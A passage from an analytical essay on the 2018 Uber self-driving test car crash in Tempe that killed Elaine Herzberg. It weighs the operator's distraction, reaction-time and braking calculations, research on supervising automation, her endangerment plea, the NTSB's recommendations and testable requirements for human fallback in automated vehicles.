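Tempe police made their own count and got a similar result. According to a newspaper account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, they found that the operator looked towards her right knee 204 times in the 11.8 miles before the crash, at about two seconds a look. These looks took up 6 minutes 47 seconds of nearly 22 minutes, a little under a third of the time. The police placed the moment she looked up at half a second before the impact, later than the NTSB did, according to *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018).

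The phone evidence is less direct. The video shows her taking a phone from a backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. Records from Hulu, a video-streaming service, show that her account played a television show without a break from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58. So a phone was playing a show, and her eyes kept turning towards a place where she had put a phone, but neither the video nor the records show her looking at the screen.

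Vasquez and her lawyers have given two other explanations. The table compares them with the NTSB's.

| Account | Personal phone | Work phone | What she was looking at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez to the NTSB, April 2018 | In her purse | On the passenger seat | ATG's tablet |
| NTSB, November 2019 | Bottom of the centre console, streaming | Location not established | The personal phone |
| Her lawyers, June 2022 | On the passenger seat, playing the show as audio | Near her right knee | Work messages |

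The tablet recorded no interaction at the time, which counts against her first explanation. Her statements about the phones also changed. According to Wired, she first told the police officers who came to collect them that she had had only her work phone in the car, then handed over two phones.

In *Demand For Dismissal*, her defence lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), told prosecutors that she had only been listening to the show, through the car's Bluetooth, which Uber allowed. They wrote that the phone by her knee was her work phone, which Uber required her to keep watching for messages on Slack, a workplace chat application. One phone had a black case and the other a metallic gold one, and the lawyers said anyone who watched the cockpit video carefully could tell them apart.

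That claim can be checked, but according to the letter, prosecutors called it an alternative account that she could present at trial. The letter is advocacy, and its locations for both phones differ from those Vasquez gave the NTSB. It also gives no times for any Slack messages, and comparing those times with her glances would be the obvious test. Police thought she sometimes smirked or laughed as she looked down, which fits either watching a show or listening to one.

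The NTSB's version, that the operator was watching a singer rather than reading a message, seems more likely but isn't certain. The difference matters little to whether she could have avoided Herzberg, because either would have taken her eyes off the road.

### How much time did the road allow?

The sensors detected Herzberg earlier than a driver probably would have. When the radar picked her up, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was 350 feet away, finishing a long curve and about to emerge from under a highway overpass. Drivers do not usually scan outside their own lane on a curve, so the NTSB accepts that even an attentive one might have missed her then. It instead measures the driver's time to react from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car reached the straight, 243 feet from the point of impact. Herzberg had just entered the lane to the car's left. The lane geometry puts her roughly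 four degrees from straight ahead.

It was dark, but the street lighting was good enough to see the pedestrian. Four nights after the crash, at about the same hour, police had an officer in dark clothes stand with a bicycle near the edge of the road while another drove the crash car towards her at 5 mph. The driver reported seeing her from 637 feet. This was a generous test, because the driver was moving slowly and knew what to look for. Wolf Technical Services, a lighting consultant, told police that Vasquez could have recognised a person walking across the road from 1,700 feet, according to Voice Media Group. The firm also concluded that every street lamp on that stretch was working, but the NTSB recorded one of six as out. The 1,700-foot figure is best read as describing the lighting rather than Vasquez's actual view of the road, since a curve and an overpass lay within that distance.

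The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight. That figure looks too small. At 44 mph the car covers 64.5 feet every second. Braking at 0.92 g, it stops in about 2.1 or 2.2 seconds and about 70 feet:

- Distance available: 243 feet.
- Distance needed for braking: about 70 feet.
- Distance left for noticing and reacting: 173 feet.
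- Time to cover 173 feet at 44 mph: about 2.7 seconds.

The agency seems to have subtracted the whole 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact. Starting from 5.6 seconds, this gives exactly the 3.5 seconds it reports, and starting from 3.9 seconds, it gives 1.8, close to the reported 1.9. This subtraction assumes that a braking car keeps covering 64.5 feet a second, but on average it covers half that. The distance method gives 4.3 seconds from first detection instead of 3.5.

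The difference matters because of how long people take to react. Crash investigators call the interval between a hazard appearing and the driver's foot reaching the brake *perception-reaction time*. Green's *Seeing Pedestrians At Night* gives about 1.5 seconds as normal when a pedestrian enters the lane. His *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time* describes a rival standard of 1.1 seconds, or 1.6 for a driver slower than 95 per cent of others.

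A driver who began reacting 243 feet from Herzberg and took 1.5 seconds to brake would have stopped about 76 feet short of her. With the same reaction time, the driver could have noticed Herzberg as late as about 167 feet away and still stopped in time. That is roughly a quarter of the distance at which the police driver saw the officer standing in for Herzberg.

The Tempe police reached a similar answer in their own reconstruction. According to Wired, they concluded that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg and called the crash "entirely avoidable". KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018) reports the same conclusion. Green thinks the police measured visibility and reaction time badly, and that many or most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg, who wore dark clothes and crossed where drivers do not expect anyone. His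 points suggest that a driver might have noticed her late. But at normal reaction speeds, the crash would have been unavoidable only if the driver had noticed her more than a second later, and even then hard braking would have reduced the speed of impact.

### Are supervisors slower than drivers?

Green's better objection is that Vasquez wasn't driving, and response times for drivers don't fit people who supervise a machine. *Death By Uber 3* reproduces results from a simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson (2009), in which a vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before entering the participant's lane. People driving manually responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4 seconds, after a session of only 40 minutes.

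On the corrected figure, an operator who took 2.4 seconds to react would still have stopped about 18 feet short of Herzberg, with about 0.3 seconds to spare, provided she started reacting as soon as the car reached the straight. By the NTSB's 1.9-second figure, she would have hit Herzberg. The agency's apparent error therefore favours Vasquez, and it affects the sort of slow but attentive operator Green has in mind.

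Larger reviews suggest that reaction time depends heavily on what the person is doing. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that people resumed control more slowly when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and faster when the situation was urgent. Most such experiments give people a clear request to take over, but Vasquez received none until it was too late to help.

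An operator who is looking at a hazard may still not prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 106 people supervise very reliable automation in cars on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers in the relevant comparison, 21 (28 per cent) crashed into the object while looking at it. The researchers had reminded drivers to supervise and explicitly told some of them about the system's limits, but neither measure prevented these crashes. Their explanation is that the drivers expected the car to deal with the object.

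This experiment is the closest to the popular account of Tempe, and it only partly supports it. Some attentive people watch a car fail without intervening because they trust it, so expectation does cause crashes. But telling drivers about the car's limits did not eliminate the problem, and nearly three quarters of them avoided the object.

Knowledge gained by experience seems to work better. Green describes a simulator study by Fu, Johns and colleagues (2020) in which the automation had to recognise pedestrians who were about to cross. When it missed some of them, the supervisors stayed alert, braked quickly and avoided collisions. When it recognised every pedestrian until a final failure, most of the supervised cars hit the one it missed. People in the first condition had learned the car's limits by seeing it fail. If that carries over to real roads, a lecture on the software's weaknesses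 would have helped an ATG operator less than encountering them regularly, and operators would have fewer failures to learn from as the company improved the software.

Research on complacency broadly supports the same conclusion. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in one of the experiments the NTSB cites, had people do several tasks at once in a simulated cockpit while a computer monitored the engines. People noticed the computer's failures much less often when its reliability was constant than when it varied, a difference that appeared after about 20 minutes. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very well. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of later work, concluded that experts as well as beginners are prone to complacency, that simple practice doesn't remove it, and that it arises when other tasks compete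 for attention.

ATG's operator also had competing tasks. She had to tag events and may have had messages to read, and if she was watching a television show, she had added that task herself. The laboratory result does not show that an operator with no other tasks would have stayed alert for a whole shift, because the experimental sessions were short. Green cites a study by Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, in which simulator drivers on a dull road began to drift after 20 minutes on average, and some after eight.

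### Comparing the possible operators

The rough estimates below combine the NTSB's recorded speeds and distances with steady braking at 0.92 g. They leave out brake delay, steering and the chance that Herzberg would have walked clear. The NTSB did not make these estimates.

| Operator | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Knows the software's limits, but looking down | No change: about 39 mph |
| Watching, but expecting the car to brake | Stops if she gives up waiting about 2.7 seconds before impact and reacts in 1.5 |
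| Looking down, alert at 1.2 seconds | About 36 mph if she brakes within a second |
| Watching, alert at 1.2 seconds | About 25 mph if she brakes within half a second |
| Looking down, alert at 2.5 seconds | Stops if she brakes within 1.2 seconds; a little over 20 mph if she takes 1.5; almost no change if she takes 2.4 |
| Watching, and knows the limits | Stops about 76 feet short with a 1.5-second reaction, 18 feet short with 2.4 |

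An operator who knew ATG's braking rules but was distracted could still have seen nothing until a second before the impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.98 seconds after the NTSB says she looked up, which is quick by any of the standards above. Once she was looking, knowing more about the software could not have helped her act sooner.

Knowing the automation's limits could have helped only earlier, by persuading the operator to keep her eyes on the road. It might have done so, since "the car will not brake hard for a person who appears late" is more specific and more frightening than "the car makes mistakes." But she already had strong reasons to watch. ATG had trained her on cars that made deliberate errors, and had forbidden phones. Wired describes a comparable case from 2013, when Google had employees test its cars on their commutes and told them to watch the road and be ready to take over.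 They typed on their phones, and some slept. Google stopped the test within weeks.

The popular account depends on an operator who is attentive but expects the car to brake. She sees Herzberg in the next lane and waits for the car to respond. How long could she wait before braking herself and still prevent the crash?

Under its own braking limits, ATG's car needed about 42 metres (138 feet) to stop from 45 mph, so it had to start braking by roughly 2.3 seconds before the impact to stop in time by itself. A person braking as hard as the road allowed could have started as late as 1.2 seconds before. An operator who knew the limits and judged the distance perfectly would therefore have had about one second between learning that the car had failed and the last moment to brake, which is less than a normal reaction time.

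The useful thing to teach an operator was therefore not to wait for the car to brake. An operator who brakes for any person in the road unless the car is already slowing hardly needs to know the automation's exact limits, because she does not rely on them. An operator without that habit might have been among the 28 per cent on Victor's test track. But she might also have become uneasy early enough to act, because a car that yields smoothly starts slowing much sooner. At a gentle 3 m/s², for example, it would need to start braking a little over 200 feet away.

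ATG could have sounded its alert when the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, without the one-second delay. This would have changed little for an operator looking down. She had to raise her eyes, find the hazard, understand it and brake, and if that took one second, only 0.2 seconds of braking remained. The alert would have helped more if she was already watching Herzberg with a foot over the pedal, because it would have told her that the car had no plan to avoid the collision. If she then braked within half a second, the impact would have been at about 25 mph. That reaction time is optimistic, but this is the situation in which ATG's own rule made sense.

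In Volvo's simulation, its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The car was then about 150 feet away and needed a little over 70 to stop, which left a distracted operator roughly 1.2 seconds to respond. Some people would react that quickly. With a more usual reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the car would have hit Herzberg at a little over 20 mph. With Merat and Jamson's figure of 2.4 seconds, the operator's foot would have reached the brake as the car reached her. Volvo's system would also have braked automatically, so it did not rely on the warning alone. A 2.5-second warning was a marginal substitute for attention.

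If the operator had been attentive and had known the automation's limits, she would probably have stopped. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Attention would have made most of the difference, but knowing the limits would have helped the minority of operators who would otherwise have waited for the car to react.

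The car could in principle also have alerted the operator when the software kept changing its label for an object near the car's path, as it did for Herzberg between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the impact, but ATG had no such alert. If one had sounded at 3.8 seconds, an operator who looked up and took 2.4 seconds to brake would just have stopped in time. The same alert would also have sounded for every other object on the loop that the software had trouble classifying, and nobody has published how many there were.

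### Does the NTSB contradict itself?

Green, a human-factors specialist who wrote the textbook *Roadway Human Factors* and has worked as an expert witness, disputes the NTSB's Tempe findings on his own website. He agrees with nearly all of the agency's analysis, and his main objection is to its reasoning about the cause. The agency itself says that people monitor reliable automation badly and that ATG put one person in that position without effective countermeasures. It then names that person's failure to monitor as the probable cause and ATG's part as a contributing factor. Green argues that if the failure was the predictable result of the conditions, the cause lies with whoever set them.

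He suggests that the NTSB follows an old habit in transport safety of treating the last person who could have prevented an accident as its cause. He cites a study by Holden (2009), which found that the agency named a human as a cause in 26 of 27 mishaps. But Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure were just as close in time to the crash, and neither became the probable cause. He also objects to the word "complacency" as an explanation for why Vasquez looked away, because her looking away is the evidence that she was complacent.

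The NTSB's recommendations give this some support. It issued six, to federal and state authorities, a body representing motor vehicle administrators, and ATG, but none to operators. To prevent another crash, it tried to change the conditions, as Green would have.

His charge of circularity is only half right, however. It would hold if the crash were the only evidence that she was not monitoring, but the camera recorded her looking down for a third of the drive before the crash. Complacency is therefore at least a fair description of what she was doing, though it is a poor explanation of why she did it.

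The best reply to Green is that the vigilance studies mostly deal with people who are trying to watch and find their attention slipping, and Vasquez's behavior was different. She put a phone by the console before she left the garage, although she knew ATG banned phone use, and her account was streaming a show at about the time she reached the public road. Her 26.5-second look came about 15 minutes into the drive, earlier than the average point at which drivers in Cummings's study began to drift. The NTSB calls it "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, made the same point in his separate statement, although he also blamed complacency.

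Green would answer that months of uneventful driving had made Vasquez comfortable enough to do this, whatever happened in the first 15 minutes of one trip. That is plausible, and other operators' behaviour supports it. Wired reports that Adam Caplinger, an ATG operator in Pittsburgh, photographed something at a red light on his first day alone in the car. He did not remember typing after the car moved off, but managers showed him video of it. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the poster telling Tempe operators to leave their phones alone, lost his job for photographing a plane's trail. Both said they would not have done it with a second person in the car. But Beltran thought Vasquez's lapse was far worse than his own.

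If the lawyers are right about Slack, the reply to Green is much weaker. The operator would have been looking down for a task the company had set her, so the reply could no longer rely on her having broken a rule. The crash would have been no harder to avoid, but ATG would bear much more of the responsibility for the distraction.

Green goes too far when he concludes, in his discussion of the NTSB, that looking away "had no effect on the outcome" because few supervisors would have avoided Herzberg even with their eyes on the road. In his earlier piece on complacency, he accepts that the operator's chances of avoiding the crash, though very low, would have been higher if she had been looking. These claims conflict, and the second fits the distances better. He also writes as if operators had been promised a timely request to take over, as at SAE Level 3. ATG had made no such promise. It told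 operators to watch the road all the time, which was unrealistic but clear.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as the cause. The crash probably would not have happened if Vasquez had been watching the road. Her lawyers argued in a court motion, quoted by Phoenix New Times, that it also probably would not have happened without Uber's failures. Both claims can be true, because removing either condition could have been enough to prevent the crash. That does not settle which condition should be called the cause.

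### How much can each explanation carry?

Distraction is the strongest explanation for why the operator didn't prevent the crash. Once the car reached the straight, an operator had about 2.7 seconds to begin braking and still stop in time. Vasquez was looking down throughout. Had she been watching the road, a normal reaction would have been fast enough, and even a slow one might have been. This is true regardless of which phone she was looking at or what she thought the car would do.

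Luck was also partly responsible. Someone who looks down a third of the time will usually be looking up, or about to, when something happens, and so can do it on many trips without learning that it is dangerous. ATG's later attention monitor would have been more useful for correcting the habit than for helping the operator react just before the crash. A chime three seconds into her last look down would have sounded about three seconds before impact, giving her slightly more time than Volvo's warning allowed. But at the same setting, the monitor would already have chimed six times in the previous three minutes, and her supervisor would have had the reports.

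The operator's lack of knowledge about the system's state explains less of the crash. The software did not identify the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, so an accurate display of its predictions would have reassured her until then. Only an alert about its inconsistent classifications, or an independent warning such as Volvo's, would have come early enough to be much use to someone looking down, and neither would have guaranteed a stop.

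The operator's lack of knowledge about the automation's design explains the crash least. Knowing more could have prevented it only by changing her habits before that night, and the evidence that telling operators about a system's limits does this is poor. The knowledge would most clearly have helped an operator who, unlike her, was watching Herzberg cross and waiting for the car to brake.

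## Who was held responsible, and did the rules change?

Prosecutors charged only the operator over Herzberg's death and decided that her employer had committed no crime. She pleaded guilty before trial, so no jury heard evidence on what she had known about the car's brakes.

### The criminal case

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. To avoid a conflict of interest, they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County, according to Jones Day (2019), a law firm. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, agreed to make only the charging decision. On 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote to her Maricopa counterpart that her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day notes that the office gave no further explanation. Fortune (2019) reported that Polk also thought the police should investigate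 Vasquez further.

Polk made this decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings on ATG's safety culture, its unreviewed camera footage and its removal of the second operator. She did not make her reasons public, so people outside her office cannot tell whether those findings would have affected her decision.

The case then returned to Maricopa County. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty on 15 September, and the court released her with an ankle monitor, according to the Arizona Daily Independent's *Maricopa County Grand Jury Indicts Backup Driver In Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash* (2020). To convict her, prosecutors would have had to prove criminal negligence, meaning that she failed to perceive a serious risk and that this failure was a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation.

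Almost three years later, on 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation from that day and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. The judge left the offence "undesignated", so that the court could later class it as a felony or a misdemeanour. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

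Endangerment was the lesser charge, but it requires a more culpable state of mind. Under Arizona law a person commits it by acting recklessly, which means being aware of a substantial risk and disregarding it, whereas a negligent person fails to notice the risk. Read literally, Vasquez admitted that she knew she was putting someone in danger, but the plea is weak evidence of what she knew because defendants and prosecutors settle on an offence when both can accept the sentence. The risk she admitted could also have been that of not watching the road, so the plea does not show that she knew how the software braked.

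Ten days after the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum. Doug Ducey, then Arizona's governor, barred the company from testing in the state. Herzberg's husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe for $10 million in 2019 over the brick path on the median, according to Streetsblog's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death*.

### What the defence said about the brakes

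The NTSB's documents do not record whether ATG told its operators that Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking were off while the ADS drove. Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, said in July 2021 that she did not know the Volvo systems were off. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, they asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury, partly because the jurors had never heard this.

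According to the lawyers, the operators' checklist once required them to temporarily disable Volvo's functions by hand before leaving the garage. After too many cars had minor accidents on the way out, Uber changed the procedure and told operators that the functions were now "activated full time". In fact, they were off whenever the ADS was driving.

Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* pointed out that the lawyers never explained why minor accidents would lead Uber to do this. One plausible explanation is that operators, who presumably drove out of the garage by hand, had no protection against low-speed bumps if they had already disabled Volvo's braking. Leaving the functions on would have fixed that. It would also fit the NTSB's account, in which the functions switched off automatically when an operator engaged the ADS. "Full time"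 would then have applied only to manual driving, but an operator who had been disabling the system by hand every shift could easily have taken it to mean that Volvo's braking now worked all the time.

If the lawyers are right about what Uber told operators about the brakes, that is the best evidence for the popular account of the crash, because the false belief would have come from the company rather than from a natural assumption about cars. But the claim rests on the lawyers' word. They cited no exhibits for it, although they attached some to support their argument about Vasquez's two phones.

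They also wrote that Vasquez did not know about the one-second wait, the missing alert or the software's trouble with jaywalkers, and after each point they repeated that Uber did know. Again they offered no testimony or training record. At least one of their statements about her experience conflicts with the official record. They wrote that she had completed the loop 73 times without ever meeting a jaywalker, but according to the NTSB, she and other operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely.

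The lawyers used her ignorance about the brakes to explain why she was looking down. They argued that, given what Uber had told operators about the car's safety systems, she had every reason to think it safe to check work messages on her phone. They did not claim that she saw Herzberg and waited for the car to brake. Their argument is a more modest version of the popular account and fits the video better, but it is harder to test because it depends on whether knowing about the brakes would have kept her from looking down.

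A judge denied the motion, according to *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*, from the Phoenix television station ABC15. The denial settled very little about the brakes, because in Arizona a defendant can use such a motion only to argue that the grand jury proceedings were unfair, not that the evidence was too weak. Prosecutors had replied that they did not have to present every theory that might help her, and that she could put her account to a trial jury. She pleaded guilty instead, so no court decided whether Uber misled her about Volvo's braking, or whether that would have reduced her guilt.

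### What the grand jury heard about stopping in time

The motion also casts doubt on one piece of evidence against her. Tempe police had concluded that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg. According to Kratter and Morrison, that figure depended on a reaction time of half a second, although the detective told the grand jury that he always used the slowest value in the published range. His own report gave that range as 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. He had based the half-second on how fast Vasquez reacted in the video.

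His calculation assumed that a driver would notice Herzberg at 143 feet and that the car, travelling at 43.5 mph, needed about 68.5 feet to brake to a stop.

| Reaction time | Distance covered while reacting | Result from 143 feet | Result from 243 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 32 feet | Stops about 42 feet short | Stops about 142 feet short |
| 1.25 seconds | 80 feet | Hits her at about 12 mph | Stops about 95 feet short |

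The lawyers said the detective's testimony left out the 12 mph collision he had calculated. If so, they had a fair complaint about the presentation, because the jurors heard that the crash was easily avoidable but not that the slower driver in his calculations would have hit Herzberg.

It does not help Vasquez much on the substance, though. The detective had already reduced his visibility distance from 637 feet to allow for drivers who were not expecting a pedestrian. The NTSB thought an attentive driver could have noticed Herzberg from 243 feet, and the last column shows that at that distance even the slower driver stops well short of her. The 243-foot estimate would have strengthened the case against Vasquez, but the lawyers argued that the grand jury should have heard it because it would have changed the conclusion. They got the opposite impression by subtracting the car's 2.1-second stopping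 time from the 3.9 seconds in which Herzberg was visible, which wrongly assumes that a braking car keeps its speed. Herzberg would probably have survived a collision at 12 mph.

Vasquez's lawyers had a stronger point about the standard of care. The detective told the jurors that he had not looked into the car's technology because most people do not have it, so he compared Vasquez with an ordinary driver. The legal standard is how a reasonable person would act *in that situation*, and Vasquez was supervising a car that drove itself. The lawyers went too far, though, when they argued that inattention cannot be a gross departure from reasonable care if it is a typical effect of automation, as the NTSB found. Drifting attention may be typical of people who supervise machines, but that does not make everything they do while bored reasonable, and a jury could have treated a television show differently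 from a wandering mind.

### Blame for the nearest person

At the plea hearing, the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Morrison, replied that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash like this was bound to happen eventually.

The defence was describing what Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person nearest a complex machine absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the machine and the organisation behind it.

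Vasquez did not choose the braking limits, the one-second wait or the single-person crew. Uber made those choices and was not charged. Bryant Walker Smith, a lawyer and engineer who specialises in automated vehicles, told Streetsblog that criminal law is easier to use against an individual than against a system of corporate decisions, and that Uber's testing programme had made this kind of distraction foreseeable.

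Vasquez's lawyers described a recorded 48-minute call in which a technical program manager at Uber told a Tempe detective that the company had moved to single operators without an approved safety assessment. The manager also said that he had proposed ways to counter inattention two years before the crash, and that Uber had turned them down because of how they would look. The lawyers were summarising the recording to help their client, so the details need caution. But the claim about the missing assessment is consistent with the NTSB's finding that ATG had no safety plan.

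The analogy fits the operator's conduct less well. Elish's main cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Both crews were at their controls, struggling to work out what their machines were doing, while Vasquez was looking at a phone. She had accepted a job that consisted largely of watching and had signed ATG's driver policies, and her company banned phones in the driver's seat. Allister Adel, then the Maricopa County Attorney, based the charge on the principle that anyone who gets behind the wheel is responsible for controlling the vehicle safely.

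Adel's principle makes most sense if ATG's instructions were clear and left Vasquez free to follow them. Her lawyers disputed both. They said Uber required operators to monitor Slack while driving, disciplined those who did not reply promptly, and let operators look away for up to five seconds at a time to do their tasks. They gave no source for the five-second rule, and the NTSB does not mention one. If the rule existed, it was very dangerous. Vasquez's last look down lasted about five seconds, and in that time a car at 44 mph covers about 320 feet, more than the distance over which the NTSB thought a driver could have been expected to notice Herzberg.

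Brady's "one job" was also a simplification, because by March 2018 the person in the driver's seat had to do the tagging as well.

How much her knowledge of the car's limits matters depends on which of these views one takes.

If the operator's duty settles the matter, as Adel thought, then what Vasquez knew about the car's limits is almost irrelevant. She had agreed to watch the road whatever the car could do, and she did not. Her conduct looks worse if she knew that the car would not brake hard in an emergency, because she would have understood that she was the only safeguard against hitting a pedestrian. If she did not know, she is still at fault, but less so. The legal test allows for this difference, because what a reasonable person would see as a serious risk depends partly on what that person has been told. An operator whose employer had assured her that Volvo's braking was always on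 would have a better defence than one who knew it was off, but she would still have to explain why she was watching a television show.

For someone persuaded by Elish, the case against Uber is much stronger if the operator didn't know the software's limits. The company would then have removed a safeguard, told her it was still there, and let her take the blame when it was missing. But the argument doesn't depend on her ignorance. Even if she had known every limit, she couldn't have changed any of them, and she would still have been watching a reliable machine alone at night, which people do badly. Her knowledge would, however, remove the suggestion that Uber deceived her.

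Smith's explanation of the crash was that the driver, Vasquez, wrongly assumed the software would be vigilant, and the software's designers wrongly assumed she would be. The claim about the designers is well supported, but the claim about Vasquez is a guess at her state of mind, and ordinary carelessness would explain her conduct at least as well.

Ordinary careless drivers, however, are seldom tried. Streetsblog cites an investigation that found that fewer than 1 per cent of Minneapolis drivers who hit pedestrians between 2010 and 2014 stood trial. Most of those collisions were presumably not fatal, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that Vasquez was not treated more leniently than other drivers because she was supervising a machine. In 2022, California prosecutors charged a driver whose Tesla had run a red light on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and killed two people.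 NHPR reported that this was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated car.

### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB (2019) sent out its six recommendations in letters dated 11 December 2019.

| Number | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator | Require anyone testing a developmental ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment |
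| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those assessments continually, including whether companies monitor their operators' attention |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts review each application before granting a permit |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do what the NTSB asked of Arizona |
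| H-19-52 | ATG | Complete its safety management system |

None of the NTSB's six recommendations asks a developer to tell its operators which safety functions it has switched off or limited. This follows from the NTSB's finding that Vasquez's knowledge was not a factor, since the agency makes recommendations about the things it thinks contributed to a crash. Three of the six mention operators' attention. H-19-49 came closest to requiring disclosure, as it would have a developer describe to the state its measures for preventing crashes or making them less severe. ATG could hardly have done that honestly without mentioning that its software would not brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision, but the recommendation would not have obliged it to tell the operator.

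Requiring companies to apply before testing would have been a large change for Arizona. When Uber moved its test cars there in December 2016, after California had threatened legal action because the company had no permit, Arizona's transportation department advertised that testers needed "no special permits or licensing". After the crash, the state acted only against Uber. In November 2019, twenty months after the crash, the NTSB found that Arizona still had no safety-focused approval process and criticised the state for not developing one.

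Whether an application would have prevented the crash depends on who reviewed it. ATG could have listed a phone ban, training and a camera in every car as its plan for inattentive operators, and a reviewer would have had to ask how often anyone watched the footage. The application requirement in H-19-49 would therefore have done little without the expert group in H-19-50.

### How the regulator replied

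NHTSA declined both requests. It replied on 6 March 2020 that developers had no agreed way to judge a self-assessment from a safety perspective, and that voluntary publication was "the best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety (NHTSA, 2020). It promised to reconsider the recommendations when there was more consensus, and asked the NTSB to record its answer as acceptable.

The lack of agreed criteria is a reasonable objection to H-19-48, because a regulator that cannot tell a good safety plan from a bad one may approve bad ones. But it is a weak objection to H-19-47, which only asked for companies to submit the documents. The NTSB wanted submission to be compulsory because it would give the states a uniform minimum to work from. A regulator can collect reports before it knows how to grade them, and having the reports is one way to learn how.

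Two of the twelve topics in NHTSA's voluntary guidance, safe fallback and the human-machine interface, come close to the problem in Tempe. The topic on education and training concerns consumers, so a company could have addressed every topic without describing what it taught the employees who supervised its test cars.

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems. If that order had been in force in 2018, the agency would have heard about Herzberg's death promptly and might have spotted a pattern in the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents. It still would not have seen ATG's plan for keeping a lone operator attentive before the company put her on the road, and the operator would have learned nothing new about the brakes.

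In December 2020, before ATG had finished the work the NTSB had asked for, Uber sold the division to Aurora Innovation, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

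## How should a robot's human fallback be designed?

Aurora, which bought ATG from Uber, now runs driverless trucks, and its staff in Texas and Pennsylvania answer when a truck requests help. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter to a US senator, Aurora requires the truck to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. In ATG's Tempe tests, by contrast, hard braking in an emergency depended on a person acting within about a second.

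Aurora's rule is a good model because anyone can test it. A tester stages each dangerous scenario, has the human give no input, and records what the machine does. Other facts of the crash also lead to testable requirements.

| In Tempe | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact | The time left after an alert exceeds the time a slow operator needs | Time many operators on surprise hazards, and compare the slowest 5 per cent with the shortest warning the machine gives |
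| The alert came only after the software had run out of options | The machine alerts the operator when it suspects a hazard | Replay recorded near misses and measure how long before the last safe moment to brake the alert sounds |
| The software would not brake hard to soften a crash | The machine reduces harm even when it cannot prevent it | Place obstacles too close to avoid and measure the speed at impact |
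| ATG switched off Volvo's braking and put less in its place | Nobody removes an independent safety function until the replacement matches it in every scenario | Run the same scenarios with the old function and with the new one |
| No record shows that operators learned which functions were off | Operators know what works in each mode | Have them predict what the machine will do in staged events |
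| The tablet showed only the route and the car's progress | Operators can see what the machine has detected and what it is holding back | Pause a simulation and ask them |
| Supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage | The system checks that the operator is attending | Have a tester look away without warning, and time the response |

### Replacing a safety function

Matching the old function in every scenario is a strict requirement. The comparison that mattered between ATG's software and Volvo's City Safety was how each responded to a person in the road a second or two ahead. A company that compared general driving ability instead would have preferred its own system, because ATG's software could make turns and obey traffic lights and City Safety could not.

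The old function is also worth keeping because it is independent. Suppose two braking systems each miss one pedestrian in a hundred. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one pedestrian in ten thousand. If half of the misses have a shared cause, such as a common sensor or classifier, both will miss about one in two hundred, so the second system only halves the risk. City Safety used its own radar, camera and software, so ATG's trouble with labels would not have affected it.

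Two independent systems can also issue conflicting commands. A developer might choose to always follow the hardest braking command, which is simpler than deciding case by case which system has priority, as ATG and Volvo eventually did. That rule is reasonable for a car, at least when nobody is close behind, but it can be dangerous for a machine that has to balance.

### What to tell operators and what to show them

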